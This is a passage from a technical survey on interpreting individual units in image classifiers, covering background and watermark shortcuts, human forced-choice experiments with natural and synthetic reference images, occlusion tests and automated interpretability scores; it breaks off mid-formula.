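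Xiao and colleagues also measured how much networks use the background when the object is visible, by cutting out objects and pasting them onto backgrounds from other photographs. Networks trained on the whole of ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points more accurate when the new background came from a picture of the same category than when it came from a random one. The same networks were correct only 12% to 21% of the time on backgrounds alone, so they relied mainly on the object. But for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network trained on the nine categories name the background's category instead.

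These networks are now old, and Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks were less affected by changed backgrounds. But newer networks still do worse without an object's surroundings. When Volkov and colleagues cropped each photograph to its largest labelled object, the accuracy of eight recent models fell by 6 to 11 points. Cropping also changes the object's size in the picture, which may cause some of the loss.

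*DORA* gives an example of how backgrounds affect the top images, using the "Siberian husky" output of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The validation photograph that activates this output most is from the category "dogsled" and shows several dogs. Photographs with snowy backgrounds also score highly. The output may respond only to huskies, in which case a team of them would produce a high value and the snow is incidental. Alternatively, it may respond partly to snow, because snow helped the network recognise huskies during training.

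### From classifiers to hidden units

Accuracy measures a network's final answers, which depend on many units. If accuracy falls by ten points when the background changes, a few units may respond strongly to backgrounds or many may respond slightly, and the drop alone does not identify those units. Most audits do not examine individual units because their purpose is to assess classifiers.

Singla and Feizi examined individual units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. They had trained this network to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, which tends to make units easier to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet categories, they chose the five units that contributed most to the network's answer. Five crowd workers looked at the five photographs that most activated each unit, among those the network had assigned to the category, along with heatmaps and images altered to increase the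 unit's activation. The workers decided whether the highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background.

For 160 of the 1,160 combinations of category and unit, a majority of raters chose a separate object or the background. Of the 232 categories, 93 had at least one such unit. These categories were chosen because several networks classified them most or least accurately, so the proportion may differ for ImageNet as a whole.

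In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the heatmap for a picture of a cougar behind wires covered both the animal and the wires, so the picture alone didn't show which of them the unit responds to. When Singla and Feizi altered the picture to increase the unit's activation, the wires became more prominent, which suggested that the unit responds to the wires.

Even this study did not measure how often top images mislead people. Its only standard was the workers' majority opinion, so if most of them misjudged a unit, their mistake would be recorded as a finding. A later check tested whether the highlighted feature also appeared in other photographs, but these were ImageNet pictures from the same category, where the same things occur together.

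### A unit that responds to watermarks

Watermarks are a useful test case because they are unrelated to the objects in a photograph and researchers can easily add them to new photographs. Some ImageNet categories have many pictures with a particular watermark. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) reports that the watermark of the picture agency iStockphoto is common in photographs of Granny Smith apples, and that Chinese characters often appear on photographs of cartons.

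Such marks can dominate a unit's top images. *B-cos Networks* (2022), a study of networks designed to be easier to interpret, describes a unit that consistently responds to writing in the 500 photographs that activate it most. These photographs come from only a fraction of ImageNet's categories. Someone who saw just a few of them might easily conclude that the unit responds to one of the objects shown.

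Bykov and colleagues found a similar unit, number 154 in the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, by automatically searching for units that behave differently from the rest of their layer. Its feature visualizations contained shapes like Chinese characters. When they ranked a million ImageNet training photographs by how strongly each activated the unit, the top 15 included pictures with Chinese watermarks.

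A researcher who has only a unit's top images, most of which show cartons with watermarks, could explain them in two ways. The unit may detect the watermark's characters, which the network has learned to use as a sign of a carton even though it should ignore them. Or the unit may respond to cartons, and the characters appear because many of ImageNet's carton pictures have them. The watermark would then be incidental, like the foliage behind a bird.

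Bykov and colleagues could decide the matter because they altered the photographs. They took 998 ImageNet pictures, made a copy of each with seven random Chinese characters in a random place, and compared unit 154's activations on the two sets. A randomly chosen picture with characters activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen picture without them 94% of the time. The sets are otherwise identical, so the characters must cause the difference. This test cannot rule out that the unit also responds to cartons.

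In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) applied the same test to 20 networks trained on ImageNet. Several of them, including GoogLeNet, had hidden units that separated marked from unmarked pictures almost perfectly. In GoogLeNet, Chinese characters also affected as many as 285 of the 1,000 outputs, including those for carton, monitor, broom, apron and safe.

### Why training and probing on ImageNet leaves both explanations open

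The photographs alone could not have settled the question for a unit whose watermark and object nearly always appear together. Let *T* be the set of top photographs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the unit responds to the watermark rather than the object are

$$\frac{P(\text{watermark}\mid T)}{P(\text{object}\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid \text{watermark})}{P(T\mid \text{object})}\times\frac{P(\text{watermark})}{P(\text{object})}$$

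The first fraction on the right compares how likely these photographs would be under each explanation. If every carton in the collection had the watermark and nothing else did, both kinds of unit would have watermarked cartons as their top images. The fraction would then be close to 1, so the photographs would barely change the odds.

The second fraction, the odds before anyone looks at the photographs, depends on the training set. A unit that detects the watermark helps a network label cartons correctly only if the watermark and cartons appear together in training. The more closely they are linked, the more useful the watermark is and the more plausible it is that the network learned it. When researchers train and probe the network on the same collection, this link also prevents the photographs from showing whether the network learned the watermark.

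Real links are looser than this, so the top photographs can be informative. *DORA* compares ResNet-18's outputs for "broom" and "safe", which look nothing alike, and finds that the photographs that strongly activate both have watermarks in common. This strongly suggests that both outputs respond to watermarks, but shops might also photograph both products against a plain background, so the pictures may share more than watermarks.

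Ranking the validation photographs instead of the training photographs helps little, because ImageNet's makers collected both sets by the same method. A watermark that often appears with cartons in one set is likely to appear with them in the other. The researcher needs pictures that contain one without the other. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, used this approach on the outputs of ImageNet classifiers and found features that were enough to produce a category's label even when its object was absent. To test a hidden unit in the same way, a researcher would record its activation on pictures of watermarks without cartons and of cartons without watermarks.

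## Experiments in which people match ImageNet images to a unit

Experiments with human observers seldom use pictures that separate one feature from another. The usual forced-choice test uses ordinary ImageNet photographs as queries. Borowski and colleagues were the first to run such a test on units in the middle of a network. Earlier studies had only asked people to predict a network's final output. Two larger studies have since adapted Borowski and colleagues' design.

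### Sorting photographs into trials

GoogLeNet contains nine blocks called Inception modules, each with four parallel branches. For their first experiment, Borowski and colleagues randomly chose one channel from each branch of each module, 36 in all. They added nine channels that looked especially easy to interpret, most of them from a list in *Feature Visualization*.

Each trial needs ten photographs from the top of a channel's ranking, nine as references and one as the query. The researchers wanted 20 different trials per channel so that the results would not depend on a few pictures. They planned to take the top 200 photographs and divide them in order into ten bins of 20. They would then shuffle each bin and put one photograph from it in each of 20 batches, so that no participant would see a much stronger set than another. They planned to do the same with the bottom 200.

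Because of the bug in their code, this dealing step put every tenth photograph into the same batch instead of every twentieth, so each batch reached only about half as far along the ranking. As a result, they used 110 photographs at each end instead of 200, and used many of them for more than one participant. According to a footnote, the strongly activating queries came from ranks 91 to 110, and the weakly activating queries came from the 20 photographs at the very bottom. By that account, only the weakly activating queries came from the most extreme bin, although a figure caption in the same paper describes all queries that way.

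The bug probably matters little for the results. Rank 110 of 50,000 is still in the top 0.22%, and the strongly activating queries had to come from somewhere near the top. Because of the bug, though, these queries activated the unit a little less than the references beside them.

Participants sat in a darkened room with their chins on a rest and had no time limit on each trial. After each answer, the screen showed which query was correct. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers mixed in a few trials in which one query was a copy of a reference image. Participants answered 2 of 180 such trials incorrectly in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second.

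### Natural, synthetic and no references

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment. They did 45 main trials with natural references, 45 with synthetic references made by feature visualization, and 45 with no references. The queries were always photographs. Participants chose correctly 92 ± 2% of the time with natural references and 82 ± 4% with synthetic ones (margins are two standard errors). When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with natural references.

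Without reference images, participants scored close to chance. This is an important control because it shows that they could not guess the answer from the query images alone, as they might have if, for instance, strongly activating photographs tended to be more striking. The reference images must therefore have supplied the information.

Scores in a forced-choice test look higher than they would in a test with more options, because guessing already gives 50%. Suppose that a participant either recognises the right query or guesses. If *k* is the share of trials in which they recognise it, the proportion correct is

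$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2p - 1$$

On this simple model, participants recognised the right photograph in 84% of trials with natural references and 64% with synthetic ones.

For the second experiment, Borowski and colleagues recruited 23 people, 10 of whom knew about convolutional networks, and tested 80 channels. Participants saw either one or nine strongly activating reference images in each trial, and in half of the conditions they also saw the same number of weakly activating ones.

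| Reference images | Experiment | Natural | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 strongly activating | Second | 73% | 65% |
| 9 strongly and 9 weakly activating | Second | 91% | 72% |
| 9 strongly and 9 weakly activating | First | 92% | 82% |

A single photograph was enough to raise the score well above chance. Adding further strongly activating references helped, as did adding weakly activating ones, and both helped more when the references were natural. The full set of natural references gave almost the same score in both experiments, but the score for synthetic references was ten points lower in the second. The second experiment used different channels and mostly different kinds of participant.

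People who knew nothing about neural networks performed as well as people who knew about them. The hand-picked channels were at most slightly easier than the random ones, which is some evidence that the published examples of interpretable units are not very unrepresentative, at least by this measure.

Borowski and colleagues also looked at individual channels, although they had only ten answers for each channel and type of reference. Everyone answered correctly for some channels whose references differed clearly in subject or shape, such as dogs against humans, food against cats, or round things against angular ones. For one channel in the last module, only four of the ten participants were right with natural references, compared with nine with synthetic ones. Another channel showed the reverse. In both cases, the researchers suspected that the harder set of references was too varied. They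 also said that they were often surprised when participants got a trial right, and that they could not tell how the participants had done it.

### Nine networks

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people find units easier to predict in networks that are larger or trained on more data. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network with 89 million. The others included several versions of ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. In each network they picked layers at random and then units at random within those layers, for a total of 767 units across the study.

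The researchers recruited more than 1,900 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker did at least five practice trials, then 40 real ones and five with obvious answers. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed too many of the obvious trials, rushed, took too long or nearly always clicked on the same side of the pair. Each unit had ten different trials, and three workers did each one. The strongly activating references came from the 180 photographs in ImageNet's training set that activated the unit most, and the queries came from ranks 181 to 200.

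With natural references, workers scored about 80% for every network. Synthetic references were less helpful for all seven networks tested with them. The researchers had no satisfactory way to make synthetic references for the transformers. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet. The 80% score is lower than the 92% in the laboratory study, but the two studies used different participants, units and photographs, so the gap has no single obvious explanation.

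Scores vary widely between units around these averages. Each unit's score is also quite uncertain, because it depends on only 30 answers. If workers choose correctly 80% of the time for a unit, and their answers are independent, its measured score will usually fall between 65% and 95%. The study is therefore much better at comparing whole networks than at identifying the units people understand best.

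The researchers released their data as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It contains every answer with its confidence rating and response time, along with the images that workers saw. The first version, from July 2023, had over 120,000 answers. The count in the final paper is 133,310, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks. Most of the rest failed at least one check, but 10,570 were rejected only because the worker had taken part before.

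Zimmermann and colleagues hoped that others would use the collection to develop automatic measures, since testing people is expensive. They estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They tried two simple measures themselves, but neither predicted how well people did. The first was how concentrated a unit's response is within the image, because people might find a feature more easily if it is in one place. The second was how rarely the unit responds, because a unit that seldom responds might respond to something more specific.

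### Less extreme queries

In all of these trials, the queries came from the far ends of the ranking. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on the ordinary ResNet-50 and a version first trained on the LAION web collection. This time they chose both the strongly and the weakly activating query from closer to the middle, but still took the references from the extremes. The table gives the position of the strongly activating query, with approximate ranks for a set of 1.28 million photographs.

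| Version | Position of the strongly activating query | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Just below the references | 181 to 200 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 12,800 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 192,000 |

Scores fell with each increase in difficulty. The paper plots the averages without printing the numbers, but it describes the drop from easy to medium as drastic, and Zimmermann and colleagues write on their project page that interpretability "breaks down dramatically" when the task is harder. With synthetic references, which they tried only on the ordinary ResNet-50, scores fell almost to chance. The paper is inconsistent about whether this was the medium version or the hard one. Units that people found easy in the original test did not reliably stay easy in the harder versions. By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every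 level of difficulty, but the pattern was similar when the researchers counted only those 63.

The medium query is more than 60 times further down the ranking than the easy one, though the difference in percentiles is small and the paper calls it a small change in the sampling. A photograph near rank 12,800 may have much less of the feature than the references do, or none.

The harder test would be unfair if the reference images came from a small, separate peak at the high end of a unit's activation distribution, because an observer could understand those images perfectly and still fail. The researchers answer that the distribution has a single peak, but one peak can contain two preferences, as the skis and dogs example showed.

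Their evidence is also indirect. They plotted the activations of 15 units from GoogLeNet, but the harder tests used the two versions of ResNet-50. Oikarinen and Weng's unit 136, which does behave differently at lower activations, is in a ResNet-50.

The test can also be unfair when a unit responds to only one kind of thing. About 6% of ImageNet's categories are birds, feather boas or quill pens. If the feather unit responds more strongly to all the photographs in these categories than to any others, a query at the 95th percentile will still contain feathers, though perhaps not many, but one at the 85th percentile will contain none. An observer who knew exactly what the unit responds to might then have to guess between a bus and a teapot. The distribution of the unit's activations could still have a single smooth peak, made up mostly of photographs without feathers.

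A low score on the harder versions could therefore mean that observers had the wrong feature in mind, that the unit responds to other things at moderate activations, or that the feature was too faint to see. In each case, observers did not learn from the reference images how the unit behaves over most of its range. This seriously limits the use of exemplars to predict a unit's response to ordinary photographs.

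Harder queries also don't reliably reveal when an observer is relying on a wrong but correlated feature. In the earlier example, where feathers and foliage have a correlation of 0.6, an observer who judges only by foliage would still be right about 96% of the time on queries at the 95th and 5th percentiles.

### Neurons and learned directions

The test gives low scores when a unit's top photographs have no visible theme, as often happens with polysemantic units. One possible remedy is to look instead for combinations of units that respond to one thing. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find a common pattern more easily in the top images of such combinations than in those of single units. The March 2026 revision reports three online experiments with 481 participants and 16,835 responses.

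The method for finding the combinations is called dictionary learning. Suppose that *A* is a table with one row per image and one column for each neuron in a layer. The method approximates it as a product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers:

$$A \approx Z D^{\top}, \qquad Z \ge 0, \quad D \ge 0$$

Each column of *D* is a direction, a fixed mixture of the layer's neurons, and *Z* gives the amount of each direction in each image. For each direction, researchers can rank images by their values in *Z*, as they would by a unit's activation, and show people the top ones.

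Colin and colleagues paired each neuron with one direction. They took the 300 photographs that activated the neuron most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest in those photographs. One group of participants then took the forced-choice test for neurons, and another took it for directions.

| Experiment | Network | Weakly activating references | Neurons | Directions |
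|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | Any subject | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet-50 | Subjects similar to the strongly activating ones | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 (an older convolutional network) | Subjects similar to the strongly activating ones | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with directions than with neurons in all three experiments. Colin and colleagues count the 78.8% for neurons as a replication, since it is reasonably close to the 83% they read off the chart for ResNet-50 in the study of nine networks.

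The choice between neurons and directions also affects which network looks easier to understand. The two networks did not differ significantly when people judged neurons, but ResNet-50 was easier to understand when they judged directions. Colin and colleagues think ResNet-50 spreads each pattern over more neurons, so looking at neurons one at a time makes the network seem harder to interpret than it is. The finding that newer networks are no easier to understand than GoogLeNet may therefore not hold for directions, although two networks are too few to tell.

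Higher scores for directions do not necessarily mean that each direction corresponds to a single feature. The method learns its directions from ImageNet photographs, and neurons for feathers, beaks and claws will often be active in the same ones, so it could easily combine them into a "bird" direction. The top images would look very consistent and people would do well, even though the direction mixed several features. Colin and colleagues are careful to define what they measure as visual coherence, meaning that people can recognise a common pattern in the top images and find it again in new ones.

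### An attempt to control for subject matter

Colin and colleagues ran Experiment II because they had noticed a problem with the standard test. In one trial of Experiment I, the weakly activating reference images made it obvious that the unit did not respond to monkeys. A participant could answer correctly by rejecting the query image that fitted with the monkeys, even though it was hard to say what the strongly activating images had in common. The researchers comment that a correct answer in such a case is little evidence that people understand the unit.

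They solved this by making the two sets of references more alike. They looked up the ImageNet labels of the strongly activating photographs and searched the 400 least activating ones for nine with the same labels. If they could not find enough, they tried broader categories, moving up the WordNet hierarchy as many as four times. This worked for all but one of the 80 units, which they dropped.

If participants in Experiment I had relied heavily on differences in subject, the control should have lowered scores sharply. The score for neurons fell by only 2.6 points, and the score for directions rose slightly. People may not have relied much on subject matter, or the control may not have removed enough of the differences in it. Colin and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and after looking through the trials they describe the control as only partly successful.

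Each step up the hierarchy loosens the match, so a husky might be paired with any working dog, and then with any dog at all. The paper also describes matching only the nine references, not the weakly activating query. If that query still shows an unrelated subject, a participant can pick the bird over the bus just as before.

The control would be least useful for the feather unit. All birds have feathers, so few if any of the 400 least activating photographs would show a bird. The closest matches would be animals such as lizards and bats, which have neither feathers nor beaks and so can't show which of the two the unit responds to. Matching by category works better for a unit that responds to something only some members of a category have, such as spots on dogs. The least activating photographs could then include dogs without spots, and an observer could see that a dog alone is not enough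 to activate the unit strongly.

### Matching birds to birds

The problem that Experiment II tried to fix is part of a broader weakness in the parrot trial. Because the references and the queries come from the same extreme of the unit's activations on the same set of photographs, a participant can match a bird to nine birds without considering which part of the bird the unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues describe the task similarly on their project page, as judging which query looks more like the strongly activating references.

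Participants' reports are consistent with this. In interviews after the laboratory experiments, they mentioned colours, edges, repeated patterns and small objects. A few had used elimination: if one query obviously belonged with the weakly activating references, they picked the other. Lay participants said that the feedback after each trial helped them learn new strategies. But participants would get positive feedback for any strategy that worked, so feedback would not discourage them from matching images by their subject.

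A program can also do much of the task just by comparing how similar the queries look to the references. Colin and colleagues describe an automated version of the test that works this way and report that its scores correlate strongly with people's. This shows that a unit can get a high score without anyone having identified its feature, though it doesn't prove that people use the same method.

The objection also affects the comparison between natural and synthetic references. A photograph of a robin shares its subject, background and photographic style with a query photograph of a parrot, while a synthetic image made for the same unit might show only a swirl of feather-like texture. If natural references do better, it may be because they give people more to match, including features that have no effect on the unit. Synthetic images also activate units about ten times as strongly as the chosen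 photographs, so they may exaggerate the feature beyond what any photograph contains. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation early to match the photographs' activations, the images hardly resembled anything meaningful.

Borowski and colleagues anticipate the objection that natural reference images have an unfair advantage when the query images are natural too. They reply that people explain a network mainly to understand how its units behave on natural inputs, so a good explanation should help people predict that behaviour. They add that supporters of feature visualization often claim it shows more precisely what a unit responds to, because it is not limited to realistic pictures. If so, people who have seen the synthetic images should predict the unit's response to photographs at least as well as people who have seen natural images, but in these experiments they did worse.

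This is a good answer to the charge of unfairness. Someone who wants to know which photographs will activate a unit is better off looking at other photographs, whether those help by showing the feature itself or the things that usually appear with it. Given this reply, it is also reasonable to expect anyone who prefers synthetic images to show that their extra precision is useful.

Success on the standard test does not show that participants identified the feature, and the test covers a narrower range of inputs than the phrase "natural inputs" suggests. Its queries are the most extreme photographs in one collection, and performance fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme ones from the same collection. A feather boa in a costume shop and a duckling with its beak hidden in the grass are also natural inputs, but the test could include such pictures only if they were at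 one end of a unit's ranking. A later study by some of the same researchers comes closer to testing what causes a unit's response by covering part of a photograph and asking people to predict the effect.

A high score shows that the unit's top photographs have something visible in common that the bottom ones lack, and that the pattern continues in photographs the observer has not seen. It also shows that people can pick up this pattern from a handful of examples, without any training in machine learning. None of this would be true of a unit whose top photographs were a random assortment, so the score is a fair way to find units worth studying further. Scores can also be compared between types of reference, or between networks, as long as the queries are equally extreme in each case.

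## Experiments that cover part of an ImageNet photograph

A photograph of a dog's face shows eyes, a nose and fur together, and so do most of the photographs that rank beside it. A researcher can separate these features by covering the eyes with a patch and running the photograph through the network again. Everything outside the patch stays the same, so if the activation changes, the patch caused the change. If *x*ₚ is the photograph *x* with a patch at position *p*, the effect of the patch is

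$$\Delta(p) = a(x) - a(x_p)$$

Δ is large over the eyes and close to zero over the nose for a unit that responds to eyes, and the reverse for a unit that responds to noses, even if the two units have the same nine top photographs.

Covering one position in a photograph is not enough to establish what a unit responds to. If activation falls when a patch hides the eyes, the unit may respond to eyes alone or to whole faces, so the fall shows only that the eyes contribute in this photograph. To find out whether eyes are sufficient, the researcher would have to show them without the rest of the face.

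### Predicting which patch matters more

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested people's understanding of units by covering part of an image. They reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit's response should be able to predict how covering part of the image changes it.

They used 18 of the GoogLeNet units from Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, two from each Inception module. For each unit, they ranked about 600,000 ImageNet training photographs by activation, then used the top ones as queries and the next ones as references. They made two copies of each query photograph and covered about 16% of each copy with a 90 by 90 pixel patch in the average colour of the pixels beneath it. They placed the patch where it left the activation as low as possible in one copy and as high as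 possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

In all, 323 crowd workers took part, and the analysis uses the 250 who passed every quality check, 50 for each type of reference. Each worker did 18 main trials without feedback. The paper's two first authors also did all the trials, as experts.

| Reference images | Workers | Experts | Workers' time per trial |
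|---|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% | 7.1 s |
| Nine natural | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% | 6.1 s |
| Five natural and four synthetic | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | 7.8 s |
| Nine natural, blurred except for one patch | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% | 3.9 s |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for workers with synthetic references, while the text and chart give 67%. Either way, workers did significantly better with references than without, but no type of reference was significantly better than another.

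The benefit of natural references is small. If we assume that workers either recognised the answer or guessed, natural references raised the share of trials in which they recognised it from 20% to 34%. The corresponding figure was 84% in the original matching task, where participants chose between two different photographs.

Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the matching task online, with 260 workers and nine of the units, which helps show whether some of that gap came from using crowd workers instead of people in a laboratory. Workers scored 84% with natural references and 65% with synthetic ones, a 19-point lead that was absent in the patch task. This would be expected if much of the advantage of natural references came from subject matter and background, which are almost the same in two copies of one photograph. However, the patch task may instead have been too hard to reveal a difference.

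### Good guesses without knowing the unit

Workers who saw no references still scored 60%, while people without references in the matching task scored close to chance. The covered photographs must therefore contain some clue to the answer. To find it, Zimmermann and colleagues scored four simple rules that use no information about the unit.

| Rule: choose the copy whose patch... | Correct |
|---|---|
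| is further from the centre | 49% |
| hides less of the main object | 63% |
| covers pixels that vary less | 63% |
| covers a region that people are less likely to look at | 61% |

Three of the researchers applied the main-object rule by eye. They applied the last rule using a program that predicts where people look in a picture.

The main-object rule may be more accurate than its 63% score suggests. In 58 of the 180 trials, the researchers' judgements gave no clear answer, often because the photograph had no single main object, so the researchers used random choices instead. The 63% is an average over the three researchers. A majority vote among them would have scored about 70%, which is higher than the workers' average with any references. Comparing a vote with an average is a little unfair, because a vote among several workers might also have beaten the average worker. But if the random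 choices were right half the time, the researchers' majority vote would have been correct in roughly 80% of the trials where the main object was clear.

These results reflect how ImageNet photographs are composed. Many show a detailed object against a plainer background, such as sky or a wall, and whatever activates a unit most is more likely to be on the object than behind it. The units came from all depths of the network, so this isn't limited to units that respond to whole objects. The centre rule failed even though ImageNet's objects tend to be near the middle. This may be because a large object extends well beyond the centre, so a patch near the edge can still hide an important part of it.

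People seem to have relied on similar cues. Zimmermann and colleagues measured the agreement between two sets of choices on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Workers with natural references scored 0.33 with one another and 0.40 with the rule about where people look. The rule's higher score may not mean much, because the margins of error overlap and a fixed rule is more consistent than another person. Even so, many workers probably chose the copy that left the most eye-catching part of the picture visible.

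Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, ran into the same problem when they adapted the test to the outputs of three networks. Each output corresponds to a class, such as "peacock" or "broccoli". In a pilot with 42 people, those who saw no references were right 83% of the time. The patch that left the activation highest was often on the background, which made the answer obvious.

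In the earlier example, a bird that covers 40% of the picture gives the feather unit an activation of 3.2. A patch entirely on feathers lowers the activation to about 1.9, while a patch on the leaves does not change it. An observer who believes the unit responds to foliage will choose the wrong copy, so the test can reveal a mistake that the matching task would usually miss. But observers who believe it responds to feathers, beaks or animals will all choose correctly. To distinguish feathers from beaks, the experimenter can cover the bird's head in one copy and its belly in the other. A feather unit would then respond about equally to both copies, while a beak unit would respond only to the copy with the head visible.

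Fel and colleagues made such a change in their main experiment by moving the less harmful patch to another object in the picture or to a different part of the same object. Among the 174 participants whose data they analysed, synthetic images made with their new method raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 2 to 2.5 compared with no references. Images made with the older method from *Feature Visualization* gave no significant improvement. Fel and colleagues did not test natural photographs as references, so it remains unknown whether these would help people in this harder version.

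### Finding the responsible region

Researchers can also use patches to make exemplars more informative, without asking people to make predictions. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied two networks with the same design, one trained on ImageNet and one on pictures of scenes. They took each unit's top photographs from a mixture of ImageNet and scene pictures and made about 5,000 copies of each, with an 11 by 11 pixel patch in a different place in every copy, on a grid with steps of three pixels. They recorded how much each patch changed the unit's activation and used the results to map the regions that mattered.

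To estimate how large a region a unit typically uses, they centred these maps on the point of strongest response and averaged them. In the last convolutional stage, a unit's output can depend on a square 195 pixels wide. The measured region was about 70 pixels wide in both networks, so it covered roughly an eighth of that square's area. Much of a full exemplar may therefore have little effect on the unit's response.

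Zhou and colleagues then showed crowd workers each unit's top 60 pictures with only the active regions visible, and asked them to name the common theme and mark any pictures that didn't fit. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the pictures fitted the theme. Showing only the active regions helps show whether a unit responds to a bird or a branch, but a region 70 pixels wide can easily contain both a beak and the feathers around it.

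Newer methods often crop the photograph according to the unit's activation map instead of using patches. This takes only one run through the network. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes a typical procedure, which enlarges the map to the size of the photograph, blurs it slightly and keeps the areas above a threshold. The procedure then crops the photograph to the largest connected area and darkens the less active parts.

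A crop can still leave several explanations open. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, crop a unit's top 20 photographs in a similar way, sort the crops into groups and use a vision-language model to propose descriptions. For one unit in ResNet-18, the top images led to two descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The researchers then generated new pictures from each description. The coat pictures activated the unit at a rate of 0.98, and the beard pictures at a rate of 0.26.

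Cropping also assumes that the cause of a response lies where the response is strongest. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) gives the example of a neuron that is active on grass near animals but not on grass alone. If a researcher masked everything except the active region, a viewer might see only grass and miss that an animal must be nearby.

The assumption is especially doubtful for vision transformers, because each token can draw on information from the whole image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied learned directions in a transformer instead of single neurons. One direction, which they call "Despair", was most active on a piece of background, but they traced the activation back through the network to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. They inspected 100 directions in each layer by eye and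 found such mismatches in about 14% of those in layer 22 and in very few before layer 9.

To check their tracing method, Han and colleagues reversed the patch experiment by adding pieces of the photograph to a blank image, starting with those the method ranked most important. The activation recovered faster than when they started with the pieces where the direction was most active. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) describes a direction whose most active pieces had no obvious theme. The traced regions showed three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Kim, Han and Kwak concluded that the direction responds to "three".

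It is less clear that marking the right region helps people predict better. In the patch test, workers whose reference images were blurred outside the most important area scored 66%, no better than those with ordinary photographs. However, the unblurred area was as large as the patch, so it could have contained several features.

### Limits of covering a photograph

A patch hides everything beneath it, so it cannot show which feature of the covered area a unit responds to. One of the easier units in the patch test seemed to respond to yellow and black, but a square over a yellow and black object hides its pattern and outline as well as its colours. Painting the object blue and white would test the colours separately. A square may also be too large for a small feature or the wrong shape for a long one, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the patch's fixed size and shape limit the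 precision of their test. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) describes masks whose shape an algorithm adjusts to the picture. Such a mask can follow the outline of a wing, but it still cannot remove the wing's colour and leave its texture.

The patch is also a new object in the picture, with straight edges and a flat surface. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions often changed even when they removed the least relevant regions first. Vision transformers avoid much of this problem because researchers can delete a region's tokens instead of painting over it.

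A single patch in a matching colour should do less damage than many black squares. Zimmermann and colleagues compared GoogLeNet's five most likely labels before and after covering part of each image, and the two lists overlapped for 97.8% of the images. This check is lenient because lists of five can overlap and still differ a good deal, and it tests the network's final labels rather than individual units. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) tested units more directly in *What is Missing?*. They pasted random 48 by 48 pixel patches into a corner of each unit's top 100 photographs. In VGG19, an older convolutional network, the average activation fell only from 2.98 to 2.68. An average can hide exceptions, though, and a unit that responds to straight edges might well respond to the patch itself.

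Covering parts of a unit's top photographs will also usually miss features that suppress the unit, because photographs containing those features are unlikely to rank near the top. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in the patches that activated each unit least, the average in VGG19 fell to 0.94, so many units respond less when certain features are present. In ResNet-50, they found units that respond to parts of one dog breed and are suppressed by parts of a similar breed.

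For the same reason, a researcher who covers parts of the top photographs can miss a unit's weaker second preference, such as dogs in the earlier example of skis and dogs.

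## Automated scores computed from the same images

The largest experiment with people covered only 767 units. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the human observer in the forced-choice test with a program that compares photographs. Their Machine Interpretability Score lets researchers examine every unit in hundreds of networks. But the photographs are chosen in the same way as in the human test, so most of that test's ambiguities remain.

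### How a program takes the test

For each unit, the researchers build 20 trials as in the study of nine networks, from the 200 ImageNet training photographs that activate it most and the 200 that activate it least.

The program uses DreamSim to measure how alike two images are. DreamSim turns each image into a list of numbers using several vision networks. The program then compares the two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. DreamSim's developers tuned it to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike.

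Let *f*(*q*, *e*) be the similarity between a query *q* and a reference *e*. The program first averages the similarity of a query to all nine images in a reference set *E*:

$$s(q,E) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{e\in E} f(q,e)$$

It does this for both queries and both sets. For each query, it then subtracts the similarity to the weakly activating references, *E*⁻, from the similarity to the strongly activating ones, *E*⁺:

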